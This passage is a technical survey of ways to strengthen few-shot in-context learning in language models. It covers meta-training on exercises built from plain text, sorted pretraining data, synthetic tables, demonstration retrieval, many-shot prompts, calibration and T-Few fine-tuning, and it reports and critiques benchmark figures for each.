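Each training sequence held several exercises of one kind, so the earlier ones served as demonstrations for the later ones, and every answer counted towards the loss. In the last kind of exercise, the label words changed from sequence to sequence, and the model had to work out what each label meant from the earlier exercises. Symbol tuning later applied the same idea to labelled datasets.

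Chen and colleagues made about a million sequences from 310,000 documents. Training a 125-million-parameter model took 24 hours on one V100 GPU, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model took three days on two V100s (144 GPU-hours).

On five SuperGLUE tasks, the larger model's few-shot average rose from 51.8 to 55.6. Training on the same documents, treated as ordinary text, left it at 51.7, so the gain did not come from the additional text. Zero-shot scores barely changed, which suggests that the training specifically improved the use of demonstrations.

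But the gain appeared only when the test prompts had the same layout as the training exercises. With the layouts OpenAI wrote for GPT-3, the trained model scored 51.1, slightly below the untrained one. One dataset, BoolQ, accounted for about two thirds of the average gain. Its score rose from 48.6 to 61.7, which is about what a model gets by answering "yes" to every question.

The second test was a set of eight text-generation tasks scored with ROUGE-L. The table compares training on the exercises with training on human-labelled tasks of other types.

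| Training | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 43.8 |
| Labelled tasks | 32.9 | 42.9 |
| Exercises from plain text | 30.0 | 45.5 |
| Both | 34.4 | 46.9 |

Labelled tasks helped the small model more than the plain-text exercises did, but slightly hurt the large one. Combining the two was best for both models. The labelled data had only about 1% as many sequences as the exercises, and when Chen and colleagues cut the exercises to that amount, they made the model worse too. The advantage of plain text here was its much greater quantity.

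### Paragraphs that share a task

Chen and colleagues' exercises come in four fixed forms. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, looked instead for tasks that ordinary writing already contains. A paragraph in which a customer complains about a hotel, for example, can serve as practice in recognising sentiment. If a program finds twenty paragraphs that involve the same task and joins them, the result resembles a few-shot prompt. Their method, PICL, has four steps:

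1. Train a small encoder, a model that turns a paragraph into a vector, on 37 labelled datasets. The training pulls together the vectors of examples from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks.
2. For each of 80 million paragraphs from web pages, Wikipedia and books, find the 20 paragraphs with the closest vectors and join as many as fit into 1,024 tokens.
3. Keep a sequence only if the paragraphs are more probable together than apart, according to GPT-2 Large.
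4. Train the language model on every token of these sequences, mixed half and half with ordinary documents.

For paragraphs z_0 to z_k, the test in step 3 is

s = [ log P(z_k, …, z_0) − Σ_i log P(z_i) ] / (total length in tokens) > 0

A positive s means that reading the earlier paragraphs helped the model predict the later ones.

Gu and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large, the model used for most of the MetaICL results, and reran the rival methods on it. The first two columns show average accuracy on seven classification datasets. The last column shows ROUGE-L on 105 varied tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

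| Model and further training | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | 105 varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, none | 55.2 | 58.2 | 34.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, more ordinary text | 57.2 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, Chen and colleagues' exercises | 51.4 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, MetaICL on the 37 labelled tasks | 60.0 | 60.0 | 35.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, PICL | 64.4 | 63.9 | 37.6 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters, none | 59.9 | 60.6 | 37.3 |

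PICL gained 9.2 points with four demonstrations, twice as much as MetaICL, and helped the 770-million-parameter model outperform a model more than three times its size. The exercises made from plain text worsened the model's performance, probably because their true-or-false questions biased its answers.

Much of PICL's classification gain came from film reviews. With four demonstrations, the three film-review datasets gained 12, 31 and 10 points, while the other four gained less than 4 on average. The 3.3-point gain on the 105 varied tasks is a better guide to the method's general effect. PICL beat MetaICL on about three quarters of those tasks. MetaICL mostly won where the answers were "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False", which its training tasks also used. PICL did much better when the same kind of answer was worded differently, such as "Correct" and "Wrong".

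PICL depends on labelled data to train its encoder. Gu and colleagues also tested a version that groups paragraphs by shared words, which needs no labels. It scored 59.2 with four demonstrations and 34.5 on the varied tasks, against 57.2 and 34.6 for training on more ordinary text. With an encoder trained on 7 labelled tasks instead of 37, PICL scored 61.6 and 35.4. The labels therefore account for most of the advantage, although a few labelled datasets can provide much of it when they are used only to sort text.

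Less labelling means more compute. The training run took just under a day on 64 V100 GPUs, or up to about 1,500 GPU-hours, and processed 13 billion tokens, 53 times as many as the original MetaICL run. These figures exclude the search for matching paragraphs.

### Related documents during pretraining

Developers can also sort text earlier, during pretraining. They usually fill each training sequence with random documents, so earlier documents don't help the model predict later ones. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, put related documents together instead. They linked each document to its ten nearest neighbours by subject, traced a path that visits every document once and moves between similar documents where possible, and cut the path into sequences of 8,192 tokens. They also removed near-duplicates, since a model can predict those by copying.

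They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on the same 306 billion tokens, in either random or sorted order. The 7-billion-parameter run took nine days on 128 A100 GPUs (about 27,600 GPU-hours) in both cases. For the sorted order, finding neighbouring documents added about 190 GPU-hours, less than 1%, and computing the path through them took 12 hours on 20 CPUs.

With 32 demonstrations, average accuracy on seven classification datasets rose from 66.0 to 71.3. The gain was 9.5 points on SST-2, about 8 on one hate-speech dataset and a news-topic dataset, and 2 to 3 on the other four. On six reading-comprehension datasets with two demonstrations, the average score rose from 37.6 to 43.2. The score on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several documents, rose from 10.5 to 21.9.

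The sorted order made the model better at using its prompt but did not increase its knowledge. On trivia questions with no supporting text, the score fell slightly, from 49.3 to 48.0. When the prompt contained relevant Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 48.1 to 51.6. The model was also more likely to follow a text that contradicted what it had learned, a tendency that instruction tuning often weakens.

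This method has the broadest evidence of those that use plain text, and it needs no labelled tasks. But only someone who is pretraining a model anyway can use it. Shi and colleagues also expected part of the benefit to fade with later fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned both models on five long-document tasks, the one pretrained on sorted text led by only 1.6 points.

### Tables generated from random causal models

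*MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of numbers as training tasks instead of natural text. The model sees labelled rows and must predict the class of new ones, as a bank might use past customers' records to predict whether a new customer will repay a loan. A program can generate any number of such tables with known answers.

The program builds each table from a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each is computed from others plus random noise:

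x_v = f_v(parents of v) + noise

In a toy version with three variables, a is pure noise, b = tanh(2a) + noise, and c = a − b + noise. The real generator works as follows:

1. Draw a random network of variables, arranged in layers.
2. Give each variable a random function, such as tanh, a sine or a step. For 30% of them, use a small set of decision trees fitted to random targets.
3. Feed noise through the network many times. Each pass gives one row.
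4. Use 5 to 50 variables as the columns, and turn some of them into categories.
5. Cut the range of one further variable at random points into 2 to 10 classes, and shuffle the class numbers so that their order means nothing.

Dong and colleagues sampled about 3 million causal models and generated one prompt from each. A prompt contained up to 1,024 labelled rows and 50 rows to classify, and the language model had to return all 50 answers as a list. The prompts contained no column names, so the language model could not use prior knowledge about features such as age or income.

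Long tables use up a model's context quickly, so the researchers compressed them. They wrote rows as bare values separated by commas instead of sentences, and turned each number into a whole number from 0 to 999:

i = round(120 z + 500), cut off at 0 and 999

where z is the distance from the column's average in standard deviations. A value half a standard deviation above average becomes 560. The two changes together save a factor of about 3 in tokens with the tokenizer of Qwen, the model family they used. Answering 50 rows at once spreads the cost of the demonstrations. If M is the number of labelled rows and N the number of rows to classify, the cost per answer is proportional to (M + N)/N. With 1,024 demonstrations, that is 48 times less than with one question per prompt.

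Dong and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA. They worried that many random tables would be unlearnable and would push the model towards always naming the most common class. So they ran a random forest, a classical method that combines many decision trees, on every table and discarded those where it did no better than guessing. For the first million tasks, they also kept only the questions that the forest answered correctly. They did not filter questions in the remaining 2 million tasks. The two stages took 100 and 200 hours on 40 A100 GPUs. That is 12,000 GPU-hours in total, more than the final OPT-IML run used for a model 25 times as large.

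The table shows average accuracy on real datasets from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare. Dong and colleagues took their generator from TabICL, a model that handles only tabular data.

| Demonstrations | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | MachineLearningLM | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | TabICL | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| 32 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 60.2 |
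| 128 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 62.5 |

The training added 6.6 points with 8 demonstrations and 15.2 with 512. As the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 512, MachineLearningLM gained 17 points, while GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025, gained less than 5. These gains come from learning from the labels, because a model has nothing to recognise in numbers without column names.

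Average accuracy rose at every step up to 512 demonstrations, but accuracy did not rise on every dataset. On one set of home-loan records, it fell from 69.0% with 512 demonstrations to 61.1% with 1,024. Those prompts can be far longer than the 32,000-token context the model trained with. The model also did worse than the classical methods on exchange-rate forecasts, strings of DNA letters and tasks with more than ten classes, none of which resemble its training tables.

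MachineLearningLM is less useful in practice than its gain suggests. A random forest with only 30 trees was still 2.4 points ahead at 512 demonstrations, and it trains on 512 rows in about a second on an ordinary computer. A language model that can run code could call one instead. MachineLearningLM might be more useful for tables that mix numbers with free text, where it consistently beat the untuned models.

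The model kept most of its general abilities after the training. On MMLU, its zero-shot accuracy fell from 73.8% to 73.2%, and its accuracy with 50 demonstrations fell from 75.8% to 75.4%. By comparison, TabuLa-8B, a Llama model that other researchers had tuned on real tables, scored 61.6% zero-shot. The results show little sign that the new skill carried over to language, since 50 demonstrations added 2.0 points before the training and 2.2 points after it. MMLU is not a sensitive test of this, because its demonstrations mostly show the answer format, but it is the only language benchmark that Dong and colleagues report.

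### Getting more from the labelled tasks

Two other methods keep the labelled tasks and add a second source of help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning Distillation*, trained a small model (the student) to copy the few-shot answers of a larger one (the teacher). Both read the same demonstrations S and the same input x. The student lowers

loss = −Σ_c P_teacher(c | S, x) log P_student(c | S, x)

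where c runs over the possible labels. If the teacher gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30%, the student learns to give the same percentages, which carry more information than the bare label. A second term trains on the true labels as in MetaICL. It has most of the weight at first and gives way to the teacher's answers as training goes on.

Training with a teacher improved the students only slightly. Huang and colleagues trained on 43 of MetaICL's classification tasks and tested on 11 others with four demonstrations. The teacher, GPT-2 Large, scored 57.0. The 355-million-parameter student scored 51.4 without the teacher and 53.6 with it, and the 124-million-parameter student scored 50.2 and 51.3. They excluded nine other test tasks on which the models did little better than chance.

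Distillation does not replace the 43 labelled tasks, because the teacher was trained on them. It can make up for having few labelled tasks, since the gain from a teacher was larger when there were fewer training tasks. The number of tasks mattered far more than the amount of data in each. On LAMA, the collection of factual questions, training on only an eighth of the tasks reduced performance by more than 10%, while using only an eighth of the examples per task reduced it by about 2%.

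*Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval for Efficient Few-shot Learning* (2023) gives the model a searchable bank of labelled examples. The model is BART-large, with 440 million parameters, and it trained on 18 question-answering datasets. For each question, a search component picks the five most similar examples from a bank covering 16 datasets. BART reads the question with each example separately and averages its predictions, with more weight on the better matches:

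P(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_k P(z_k | x) P(y_i | x, z_k, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where z_k is the k-th retrieved example and y_i the i-th token of the answer. Training took about 14 hours on one A100 GPU. The model then fine-tuned for 30 to 60 minutes on a few examples of each test task, so this is not pure in-context learning.

Every version in the table had this last fine-tuning. The scores are F1, which for question answering measures word overlap with the right answer. The last row averages five classification datasets, mostly scored by accuracy.

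| Test | No meta-training or retrieval | Meta-training only | Meta-training, retrieves Wikipedia passages | Meta-training, retrieves examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.9 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 83.9 |
| BioASQ | 63.0 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| QASC | 82.6 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| TriviaQA | 65.2 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 62.9 |
| TextbookQA | 37.7 | 38.2 | 27.7 | 37.2 |
| Classification | 62.7 | 67.8 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

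Retrieving examples added 7.3 points on SQuAD over meta-training alone but lowered scores on TriviaQA and TextbookQA, which have much longer passages. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the model tended to do better when the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved examples, so it was partly copying.

The 10.6-point gain on classification is more surprising, because the training tasks were all question answering. Nearly all of the gain came from natural language inference, where accuracy on one dataset rose from 50.1% to 72.9%. Retrieving Wikipedia passages worked almost as well, so similar demonstrations explain little of that gain.

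### How far the gains carry

Tuning on a generated task can strengthen in-context learning on similar tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 generated six-digit additions and tested it on additions of six to ten digits. The model improved more when each addition was a separate training item than when all 20,000 formed one long text, so putting many examples of a task into one sequence is not enough by itself.

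There is a theoretical reason to expect gains to be limited to tasks similar to the training tasks. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token of varied sequences will learn to adapt to its context, and that how well it does so on a task depends on the collection of tasks it was trained on. They checked this on artificial sequences. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) derives a bound on few-shot error from the number of training tasks, the number of examples in each and the number of demonstrations at test time.

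The gains were mostly on tasks like those in the training data. Plain text contains many language tasks, and methods that sort it improved classification, reading comprehension and text generation. Random tables contain 3 million variations of one kind of task, and training on them produced large gains only on other tables. Sorted text is therefore the better substitute for labels on ordinary language tasks. The gains from sorted text were found in models of at most 7 billion parameters without post-training, and none of these studies measured how much would remain in a current instruct model.

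## Can better prompts match meta-training without any training?

Better prompts close much of the gap with meta-trained models, and on some tasks all of it. With a written instruction and 16 demonstrations, GPT-2 Large without meta-training came within 1.7 points of the best meta-trained version. On intent classification, choosing demonstrations similar to the query added about 26 points over random ones, far more than meta-training usually adds. Prompts did worse on natural language inference, where a cheaply instruction-tuned model without demonstrations clearly beat its base version with them.

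### Adding a written instruction

Min and colleagues tested written instructions on 12 test tasks and also measured how much instructions help an untrained model. The table gives average scores, with the score for the worst of five sets of demonstrations in brackets. In the right-hand column, the MetaICL models' training data also included instructions.

| Model and scoring | No instruction | With instructions |
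|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no demonstrations | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| Untrained, 16 demonstrations, direct scoring | 34.5 (31.5) | 45.2 (42.3) |
| Untrained, 16 demonstrations, channel scoring | 39.0 (35.4) | 39.6 (35.3) |
| MetaICL | 40.4 (37.7) | 43.2 (41.0) |
| Channel MetaICL | 42.2 (40.0) | 46.9 (44.2) |

The instruction added 10.7 points to the untrained model's ordinary few-shot score. It added only 0.9 points without demonstrations, so the model needed both. With both, it scored 45.2, which is 2 points above plain MetaICL with instructions and 3 points above Channel MetaICL without them.

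This weakens the case that a small model needs meta-training. The main MetaICL results compare models on prompts without instructions. With such prompts, the best trained model leads the best untrained one by 3.2 points on these 12 tasks, and adding instructions to both cuts the lead to 1.7. With instructions, only the channel version of MetaICL clearly beats all the baselines, although Min and colleagues make that claim for MetaICL in general. They also say that templates from earlier work did not consistently improve few-shot scores in their preliminary experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of almost 11 points.

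Instructions helped more after meta-training, adding 4.7 points to Channel MetaICL but only 0.6 to the untrained model with channel scoring. The instructions ask for an answer, but channel scoring makes the model predict the input from the answer, so a model probably needs practice to make sense of them. The trained models in this test also saw about half as many tasks as in the largest MetaICL run, and more tasks might have widened their lead. With only 12 test tasks and one model of 770 million parameters, a difference of 1.7 points is weak evidence either way.

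### Correcting a preference for certain labels

Calibration measures and removes a model's general preference for certain labels, such as the last one in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues, who documented the problem in GPT-3, proposed giving the model the same prompt with an empty or meaningless input in place of the query. The probabilities it then assigns to the labels show its preference, and dividing by them gives the corrected choice:

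argmax_c P(c | demonstrations, x) / P(c | demonstrations, empty input)

Suppose that the query is a favourable film review and the prompt ends with a negative demonstration. (These numbers are invented.)

| Label | Probability for the review | Probability for an empty input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| negative | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Direct scoring picks "negative", but the corrected score picks "positive" because the review made "positive" twice as probable as it was with no input. If the demonstrations stay the same, the model needs to process the empty input only once.

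Min and colleagues tested this correction as a baseline, and it helped much less than channel scoring. Across the seven splits of training and test tasks, it raised the untrained model's average from 37.3 to 38.4, while channel scoring raised it to 43.2. Most of the gain came from paraphrase detection, where the score rose by 4.9 points. The score on natural language inference fell by 1 point, and the average for the worst set of demonstrations fell from 34.6 to 33.2.

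On the 12 tasks with instructions, calibration added 3.2 points when the prompt had no instruction and took away 3.3 when it had one. One possible reason is that calibration divides by a single rough estimate, which magnifies any error in it. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.02 for an empty input and 0.05 for a review, the ratio is 2.5, and the calibrated prediction is "positive" even though the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for that review. Calibration therefore helps when prompts are weak, but a clear instruction helped more on these tasks.

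### Choosing which demonstrations to show

A user with many labelled examples can pick different demonstrations for each query. The usual method is retrieval by similarity. A program turns the query and every labelled example into vectors, and compares them by

similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The k most similar examples go into the prompt. An alternative is to choose for diversity, for instance by sorting the examples into groups and taking one from each, so that the prompt covers more of the task.

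Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, compared twelve ways of prompting on four intent-classification datasets with 54 to 150 labels. They used five open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, 1,000 deliberately difficult queries per dataset and five demonstrations per prompt. Their own method, Meta-Sel, trains a small classifier to predict whether a labelled example has the same label as the query:

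score = σ(w₁ × similarity + w₂ × length ratio + b)

σ converts the sum into a probability, and the length ratio is the length of the example divided by that of the query. The vectors are word counts, with more weight on rare words. The classifier learns from 18,000 pairs of labelled examples, and training takes less than five seconds on one processor core. Selecting demonstrations takes one pass over the labelled examples and no calls to the language model.

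The table gives the average accuracy of the five models. The similarity method in the fourth column also favours examples whose labels are common.

| Dataset | Random | Diverse | Similar, favouring common labels | Meta-Sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| Clinc | 62.2 | 59.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| HWU64 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| LIU54 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 82.7 |

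Meta-Sel beat random selection of examples by 13 to 33 points, while choosing examples for diversity added at most 7 points and lowered the score on Clinc. Nearly all of Meta-Sel's advantage comes from similarity. Its learned weight on the length ratio was close to zero on every dataset. In a separate test of 500 Banking77 queries with Qwen3-8B, Meta-Sel scored 92.3% and similarity alone scored 91.9%, a difference of about two answers.

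The gains are so large partly because there are many labels. With 77 intents, five random demonstrations include the correct intent only about 6% of the time. Retrieval usually puts it in the prompt, where the model can copy it. Llama-2 7B scored 2.1% on Banking77 with random demonstrations and 81.1% with Meta-Sel, which suggests that the search produced much of the gain. None of the twelve methods returns the label of the nearest example without a language model, so the study does not measure how much the model added.

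Retrieval can also lower scores. On Clinc, GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, scored 91.6% with random demonstrations and 84.6% with Meta-Sel. Wang and Jia suggest that similar wording misleads a capable model when many intents are closely related, such as setting a reminder and setting a timer. Small differences in this study deserve little weight, however, because two of its baselines both choose demonstrations at random, yet Qwen3-8B scored 67.6% with one and 85.4% with the other on Clinc.

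For this kind of task, retrieval seems to do about as well as meta-training. He and colleagues meta-trained Mistral 7B with five demonstrations per sequence, and it reached at most 86.8% on Banking77 with up to 1,500 demonstrations in the test prompt. Wang and Jia's models scored between 80% and 92% with five retrieved demonstrations. This comparison is rough because the models and queries differ. Retrieval also needs labelled examples from the task itself, and these datasets provided 9,000 to 20,000 each.

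### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Many-shot prompts take a lot of compute to process unless the operator caches them, and retrieval prevents most caching because it changes the prompt for every query.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combined caching with retrieval. Their prompt starts with a fixed, stored block of demonstrations and ends with the 20 most similar to the query. The fixed block is either random or chosen by k-means clustering, which sorts the test inputs into groups and picks labelled examples close to the centre of each. They tested prompts with 0 to 200 demonstrations on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using four datasets:

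- ANLI, a difficult natural language inference dataset
- TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types
- GSM Plus, a set of school mathematics problems
- MetaTool, which tests whether a model picks the right software tool

They estimated cost by counting the pairs of tokens that the attention layers compare. If the prompt has n tokens and nothing is stored, the count grows as n². If c tokens are stored, and the retrieved demonstrations and the query have s and t tokens, it grows as

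c(s + t) + (s + t)²

Because n = c + s + t, this equals n(s + t), and the saving is a factor of n/(s + t). If every demonstration is as long as the query, the factor is 51/21 ≈ 2.4 with 50 demonstrations and 201/21 ≈ 9.6 with 200. These figures agree with the roughly twofold and tenfold savings that Golchin and colleagues report.

With that much computation, the mixed prompts matched full retrieval where retrieval was the best method, and they beat it on some datasets, including ANLI and MetaTool. On TREC with 50 demonstrations, adding the retrieved examples to a clustered block improved results by more than 11% with Flash and more than 6% with Pro. Golchin and colleagues describe their method as needing about as much computation as a fully stored prompt, but their formula gives (s + t)/t times as much, or 21 times in this example. All of these computation figures are calculated rather than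 measured, because Google does not publish how much its models use.

On TREC, scores with full retrieval barely changed after 50 demonstrations, since the most useful examples were already in the prompt, while scores with random demonstrations were still rising at 200. On the other three datasets, the two methods reached similar scores within 200 demonstrations. Golchin and colleagues also tested three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard with only 100 labelled examples available. Replacing some of them with repeats of the examples most similar to the query improved results by about 3 to 6% over using all 100 once. Each test had 150 items, so the gain was about five to nine correct answers.

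Long prompts alone did not match meta-training in the one direct comparison available, an experiment by He and colleagues with Mistral 7B. Even with up to about 1,500 demonstrations, the untrained model scored 4 to 34 points lower than the model trained on full-length prompts. The gap was widest on Banking77, where the trained model reached 89.8% and the untrained model 55.8%. He and colleagues did not test retrieval, which might have narrowed the gap on the two intent tasks.

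### Long prompts of worked solutions

Worked solutions behave differently as prompt examples. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 worked solutions on mathematics problems and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective stories. One geometry solution can be 30 times as long as a Banking77 example, so fewer solutions fit into a prompt.

On classification tasks, ordinary instruct models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B improved steadily as the number of demonstrations grew. On reasoning tasks, their scores were unstable and often fell, and even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes lost accuracy. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did improve on mathematics with more demonstrations.

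Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' gains as nearly steady, but their detailed scores are less regular. Each cell below gives accuracy with the demonstrations in their original order, then in an order chosen by the researchers' method.

| Test and model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0 / 81.2 | 74.7 / 78.1 | 75.4 / 80.8 | 75.8 / 76.0 |
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2 / 65.6 | 65.8 / 68.3 | 65.1 / 68.9 | 73.1 / 73.9 |
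| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.6 / 89.3 | 91.1 / 92.6 | 88.6 / 92.0 | 91.5 / 91.9 |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.7 / 85.6 | 88.0 / 87.9 | 86.3 / 87.8 | 90.9 / 90.7 |
| DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 | 80.5 / 80.5 | 82.5 / 83.1 | 83.8 / 85.1 | 85.7 / 88.3 |
| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | 76.0 / 76.6 | 74.0 / 75.3 | 70.8 / 73.4 | 72.7 / 75.3 |

In the original order, GPT-5.2's geometry score did not improve between 16 and 128 demonstrations, and Qwen3-14B's DetectiveQA score fell. Qwen3-14B's geometry score was flat up to 64 demonstrations and then rose by 8 points.

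The ordering method treats the prompt as a path. It turns each worked solution into a vector e_i and measures how sharply the path turns there:

θ_i = the angle between (e_i − e_{i−1}) and (e_{i+1} − e_i)

A program then looks for an order in which neighbours are close together and the turns are small, so that the subject changes gradually. The search takes under a minute on an ordinary processor. Across the 24 comparisons in the table, the new order added 1.6 points on average, and at most 5.4. Chung and colleagues also tested orders that kept similar solutions together but made the turns sharp. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 of those comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. Order therefore matters for long reasoning prompts. The spread between random orders grew with more demonstrations, whereas in classification it usually shrinks.

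Retrieval by similarity, which worked well for intents, failed here. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, solutions to the most similar questions helped less than solutions to the least similar ones or an unselected set. Two problems can look alike but need different methods. Solutions the model wrote itself worked better than those supplied with the dataset, sometimes even when their final answers were wrong.

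Chung and colleagues argue that the models learn procedures from the solutions. To test this, they replaced every solution in the prompt with the first one and kept the questions and answers. This made no clear difference with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered accuracy on geometry from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. Even with the wrong solutions, Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 points between 16 and 128 demonstrations, against 9.4 with the right ones, so most of its gain came from something other than the worked steps.

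### Base models with demonstrations against instruct models

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) compares which tasks Llama-2 13B can solve through prompting and through instruction tuning. The tests gave demonstrations to the base model but not to the tuned one. Tuning used 20,000 examples from FLAN's tasks and took about eight hours on one GPU.

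| Task | Relation to the tuning data | Chance | Base, with demonstrations | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (natural language inference) | included | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | included | 50 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| QNLI (natural language inference) | same type | 50 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | same type | 50 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | other type | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
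| GSM8K (school mathematics) | other type | 25 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | other type | 20 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Causal judgement | other type | 50 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

The base model with demonstrations was slightly or clearly ahead of the instruction-tuned model on all six tasks of types that the tuning data left out. On three of the six, including causal judgement, both models were close to chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings no fundamentally new abilities, and that a model's pretraining limits what it can solve. They also report that the two versions' scores correlate across tasks, but this is weak evidence because easy tasks are easy for both.

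Results on natural language inference contradict the strong form of their conclusion. On QNLI, the base model was at chance even with demonstrations, and the tuned model scored 10 points higher without having trained on that dataset. It had trained on other inference datasets, but a further experiment removed all of those. After tuning on the remaining types of language-understanding and text-generation task, the model scored 66.3 on QNLI and about 52 on MNLI, another inference dataset, compared with 51.5 and about 42 for the base model with demonstrations. The gain may be a new ability or better access to an old one, but a user with only the base model and a few demonstrations would not get it. Someone with both versions could also average their weights, which takes no training and usually gives better few-shot scores than either.

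The study never gives the tuned model demonstrations, so it does not measure the best that model can do.

### Earlier tasks in the same prompt

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a series of tasks in a single prompt can have a similar effect to meta-training without changing the model's weights. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

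In the simplest experiment, the prompt described five machines, each of which turned x into y by its own linear rule, y = ax + b, plus noise. The model had to predict y for five values of x per machine and saw the right answer after each prediction. The slopes a averaged −2 and the intercepts b averaged −100. The model expected positive, rising functions at first, but after two machines it expected negative, falling ones. Its error was lower on the fifth machine than on the first.

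A second experiment used five casinos, in each of which the model chose between two slot machines for ten rounds. Its choices improved in later casinos. After four casinos it matched a simple strategy that always picks the machine with the best record so far, but it still did worse than one that also tries machines whose payoffs are uncertain. Its estimate of the average reward also moved closer to the true value of 0, from 545 before the first casino to 6.5 by the end.

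The last experiment used 42 real datasets in which the model had to predict a number from five others. With earlier tasks in the prompt, it matched Bayesian linear regression and came close to a random forest, though each task had only five data points, which leaves a random forest little to learn from. Most of the improvement was in the first guess, before the model had seen any data from the new task, because it had learned from the earlier tasks that all the answers lay between −1 and 1.

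A sentence in the prompt could provide some of this benefit by stating the range of the answers, just as an instruction can state what a classification task is. But the gains were also larger when the earlier tasks resembled the new one, as with the training tasks in meta-training. GPT-4 showed the same effect on the real datasets, though its predictions were slightly worse than the older model's. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested no language tasks, so their results cannot show whether a prompt full of other classification tasks would give a model without meta-training the few points that MetaICL gained.

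## Is it cheaper and better to fine-tune on the target task itself?

Fine-tuning on the target task usually beats prompting the same model once there are a few dozen labelled examples, and a run can take as little as half an hour on one GPU. It works best when combined with multitask training or in-context demonstrations. T-Few, the best-known recipe, starts from a model already trained on dozens of tasks, and the largest gains since T-Few come from fine-tuning on prompts that contain demonstrations. Prompting does about as well with fewer than ten examples and in translation, and it is the only option when users cannot tune the best model.

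### How T-Few works

Liu and colleagues designed T-Few as a fixed recipe for tuning T0, the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, on 20 to 70 labelled examples of a new task. The recipe freezes T0's weights and trains a few vectors that rescale its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers. Liu and colleagues call this method (IA)³. Each layer then computes

attention = softmax( Q (l_k ⊙ K)ᵀ / √d ) (l_v ⊙ V)

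feed-forward = W_2 ( l_ff ⊙ γ(W_1 x) )

where Q, K and V are the query, key and value vectors, d is the length of a key, W_1 and W_2 are frozen weight matrices, γ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training changes only l_k, l_v and l_ff. All their entries start at 1, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. If training moves one entry of l_v to 1.2, the model amplifies that feature by a fifth, and an entry of 0 would switch the feature off.

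An operator with many tasks can keep one copy of T0 in memory and answer queries for different tasks in the same batch, using each task's own vectors. An operator with one task can permanently multiply the vectors into the weights, which removes the small amount of extra computation. Tests on the 3-billion-parameter T0 compared (IA)³ with LoRA and eight other parameter-efficient methods, and only (IA)³ beat fine-tuning all the weights.

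T-Few classifies by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers, so Liu and colleagues added two losses to the usual one. The unlikelihood loss pushes down the M tokens of the wrong candidates:

L_UL = −(1/M) Σ log(1 − P(wrong token))

The length-normalised loss trains the model to rank the right answer first by average log probability per token, β:

L_LN = −log [ exp β(right answer) / Σ_c exp β(c) ]

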